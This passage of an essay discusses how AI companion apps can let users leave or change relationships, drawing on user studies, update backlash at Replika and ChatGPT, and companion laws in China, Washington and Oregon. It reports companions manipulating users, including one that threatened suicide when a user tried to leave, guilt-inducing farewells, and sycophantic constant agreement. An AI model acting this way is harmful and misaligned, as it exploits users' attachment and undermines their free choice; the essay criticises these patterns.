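Sometimes the product itself makes leaving difficult. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When another tried to break up with a companion that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. A third found that arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with it.

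Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. The study shows what a company should look for in its own product, but it can't show how common these patterns are because it had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their companions. The researchers recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

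Removing this pressure won't be enough for everyone. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed 318 posts, apparently by teenagers, about relying too much on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Fifteen posts described quitting and then returning. Some teenagers had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. In 18 posts, new friends, partners or activities had reduced the poster's use of the app, sometimes without the poster deciding to stop.

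*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined 79 Reddit entries about attempts to recover from heavy use. The most common approach, in 28 entries, was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. Others found different outlets (12), took up hobbies (8) or sought real connections (7). Deleting worked for some people but not others. People chose their own methods, so we can't tell from these numbers which works best, but deleting the app is not enough for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

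The study of teenagers proposes that companies design for "ease of exit". Conversations would reach natural stopping points, and users could save their place, set their own limits and get support from peers. The idea of saving comes partly from research on video games, where players were less frustrated when they could save before leaving. The researchers have not tested these features on AI companions.

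#### Pausing or ending

Researchers disagree about how final an exit should feel. Afsaneh Razi, whose laboratory led the study of teenagers, wants people to be able to leave "without a sense of abruptness or finality", according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends clear endings. It found that users who thought a change in their companion was reversible often got stuck trying to repair it. Those who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, although they may already have been more ready to leave.

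A company can offer both a pause and permanent deletion if it labels them clearly. Many of the repair attempts followed changes that companies had imposed, which left users unsure whether the old companion still existed. Someone who pauses her account until September knows her companion still exists. If she chooses permanent deletion instead, the company should let her save her chats before it deletes the companion, and it should not send messages inviting her back.

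The same paper includes a prototype companion that suggests ending the relationship once the user has made progress with human friends. The suggestion could help someone who has asked for support in leaving. But the widower might well endorse his companion, so for him it would be a rejection based on the designer's idea of progress.

#### Grief after a change

Even a change the user requested can feel like a loss. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

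*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study, led by De Freitas, of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
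| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The mental health figures are based on words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", not on clinical assessments, and people who post on Reddit are probably more involved than most users. OpenAI announced its change in advance and the reaction was milder than at Replika, but Replika is also built for intimate relationships, so the comparison can't show whether the warning helped.

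When a user asks for a change, the company should alter only what she rejected, tell her when it will happen and let her reverse it. Ruth, for example, may be glad that the chatbot no longer judges her quarrels but still miss being told she was right.

### If she is undecided

An undecided user may still want to talk to her chatbot this evening, so the company needs an interim arrangement.

| Default | Advantage | Drawback |
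|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | She loses nothing she values. | The company may profit from her indecision, and the dynamic keeps influencing her. |
| Stop the behaviour until she decides | It no longer influences her answer. | She may miss it, and the change may upset her. |
| Use a milder version | She keeps some of the benefit. | The designer decides what counts as mild. |
| Try each version for a month | She can compare them from experience. | It takes two months, and she may find it a chore. |

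The company can start by asking Ruth which of these she prefers. She may know what she wants for the next month even if she is unsure about the relationship. If she has no preference, a reasonable default is for the AI to comfort her for a month without judging who was right, as long as the company tells her and lets her switch back. Even a mild change could hurt the widower, who relies on his companion every evening, so it would be safer to leave his companion unchanged until an agreed date.

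People seem to value being asked in its own right. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o. Posts that presented the change as forced were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but they didn't express more grief. The sample was small, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

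### Whether to remove some behaviour without asking

Some AI companions try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. A company could disclose this and ask each user what she wants, or it could stop the behaviour for everyone.

The argument for stopping the companion's plea is that labelling it still leaves the user to resist it, even though she has already said she wants to go. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users can feel guilty even when they know the companion is artificial. Chen and Hiniker point to rules for other products that move the burden to the company. In response to a British law, for example, the dating app Bumble detects and blurs nude images before the recipient sees them.

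Since July 15, 2026, China has taken this approach for all users of companion services. Its rules require a company to end the service promptly when users ask to leave, and forbid it from obstructing them by continuing the interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

The argument against removing the behaviour is that it also takes the choice away from people who approve of it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants chose an app because it could create explicit images, while others found sexual content intrusive. Someone might also enjoy a jealous character who begs her to stay, as she might in a novel. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that chatbot laws try "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", which many adults would rather determine for themselves. Broad rules can also be hard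 to apply. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to the bill's vague definitions. It might be unclear, for example, whether a ban on making users feel guilty covers a companion that says it will miss them.

Bumble blurs images but lets recipients choose to view them, and AI companies could adopt a similar compromise. A company could switch off a behaviour without asking the user first, provided that the behaviour works against something she has just said she wants and that people who like it can turn it back on. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye meets both conditions. A user could allow it within a story, but no character should plead with her when she is actually closing the app or deleting her account. Most people never change a default, so some who would have enjoyed the pleading will miss out, but that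 is a small loss compared with making it harder for others to leave.

The chatbot's constant agreement with Ruth doesn't meet the first condition, because she asks it who was right and likes the answer. The company should therefore tell her about the pattern and let her decide what to do about it.

### Minors

Lawmakers have been more willing to remove such behaviour for children. From January 1, 2027, companies in Washington State must take reasonable measures to stop AI companions from using manipulative techniques on users the companies know to be minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a child wants to end a conversation, reduce use or delete an account, as well as romantic bonds and excessive praise meant to foster attachment. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon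 Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Oregon has a similar rule about simulated distress and applies its protections whenever a company has reason to believe that the user is a minor. China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors.

Teenagers can still reflect on their use. In the study of Character.AI posts, 40 posts described realising that their use had become unhealthy, and 36 asked for advice on quitting. A teenager's "No" should therefore take effect immediately, but her "Yes" should not unlock behaviour that the company has to keep from minors. Treating the two answers differently would be unfair to Ruth, but it is easier to justify for a 14-year-old, because she has less experience of relationships to judge by and the company can ask her again when she is an adult.

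Companies can sometimes protect teenagers from a behaviour without taking away the companion. When Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat, many reported distress or confusion. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, some users supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing a source of comfort and creativity. One person left a platform that asked to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. If a company has to end a service for minors, it should give them notice, let them save their chats and help them find human support.

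### People in crisis

When a user may be about to harm herself, the service should address her safety before showing her a notice about sycophancy or raising questions about her relationship with the chatbot. Washington's law requires every companion service to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users of any age to crisis support. Companies must also publish how many referrals they make each year.

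China goes further and requires companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to a user's life. This could save someone who is unable to ask for help. But it could also discourage people from confiding suicidal thoughts, or alert a violent partner whom a woman named as her contact when she signed up.

During a crisis, the company should immediately stop any companion behaviour that encourages self-harm or keeps the user away from other people. It should otherwise avoid sudden changes in the companion's manner, which she could take as rejection. It should decide in advance when the crisis procedure ends, for example a week after she says she is safe, and then give her back the choice. Without a set end point, the company could keep overruling a user for as long as she remained sad.

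### How to judge success

A fall in use does not by itself show companies or researchers that they have succeeded, because people use chatbots less for many reasons. In 17 of the 318 posts about Character.AI, users had left or cut back because they found the app too censored. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion, felt rejected after an update made it more distant, and stopped using it. Neither case shows that anyone got the relationship they wanted. But Ruth might talk to her chatbot just as often after it stops taking sides, and be much happier with it.

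A better measure is the share of users whose arrangement with the AI is one they would endorse on reflection. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that always agrees with them. On reflection, 700 would endorse this and 300 would reject it. After being told about it, 120 of the 300 change the arrangement, while 30 of the 700 leave in alarm before thinking it over.

| | Would endorse | Would reject | Total |
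|---|---|---|---|
| Matches before disclosure | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Matches after disclosure | 700 − 30 = 670 | 120 | 790 |
| Changes after disclosure | 30 | 120 | 150 |

The number of matches rises from 700 to 790. If we counted changes instead, all 150 would count as successes, including the 30 people who lost something they would have endorsed.

Counting changes also favours notices that frighten people. Suppose a more alarming notice led 240 of the 300 to change the arrangement but drove away 200 of the 700. It would produce 440 changes, almost three times as many, but only 740 matches.

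The designer should report results separately for users who would reject the dynamic and users who would endorse it, because a failure in one group may not show in the total. If nobody read the notice, the 700 users who would endorse the dynamic would still count as matches, giving a total of 70%, but none of the 300 who would reject it would have been helped. In the original example, 40% of those who would reject the dynamic have changed it, and 96% of those who would endorse it have kept it. The designer should also delay the notice for a random group of users, since some people would have changed the arrangement without it.

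Many users will never reach a verdict. If only 400 of the 1,000 do, and 340 of them have a matching arrangement, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 34% to 94%. The designer should publish the number of missing verdicts instead of assuming that silent users are content. The designer should also count undecided users separately, and could report how many of them have the interim arrangement they chose.

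A company could also cheat by changing the verdicts. If it persuaded 200 of the 300 users to say they liked constant agreement, matches would rise from 700 to 900 without any change to the chatbot. Someone independent of the company should therefore check the wording, collect the verdicts, and ask the users again a few months later.

Even a good score can conceal harm to some users, so the designer should watch for four signs of failure:

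- Alarm: people delete the app within minutes of reading the notice, and some come back a few days later. The designer should soften the wording and make it clear that nobody has to decide at once.
- Shame: people hide their chats, turn off the analysis or say that they feel judged. Eighteen of the Character.AI posts already expressed shame or embarrassment, which a clumsy notice could easily make worse.
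- Habituation: people close each notice faster than they could read it. Sending fewer notices, and only when there is something new to report, may help.
- Dependence on the tool: Ruth starts checking every evening whether the tool approves of her conversation. She has then begun to defer to the tool in much the same way as she deferred to the chatbot.

To find out whether Ruth is learning to recognise the pattern herself, the designer can ask her to guess the count before she sees each summary. If she guesses three out of eight in July when the answer is seven, but correctly guesses six out of seven in October, she probably needs the summaries less. The tool could then offer to stop sending them.
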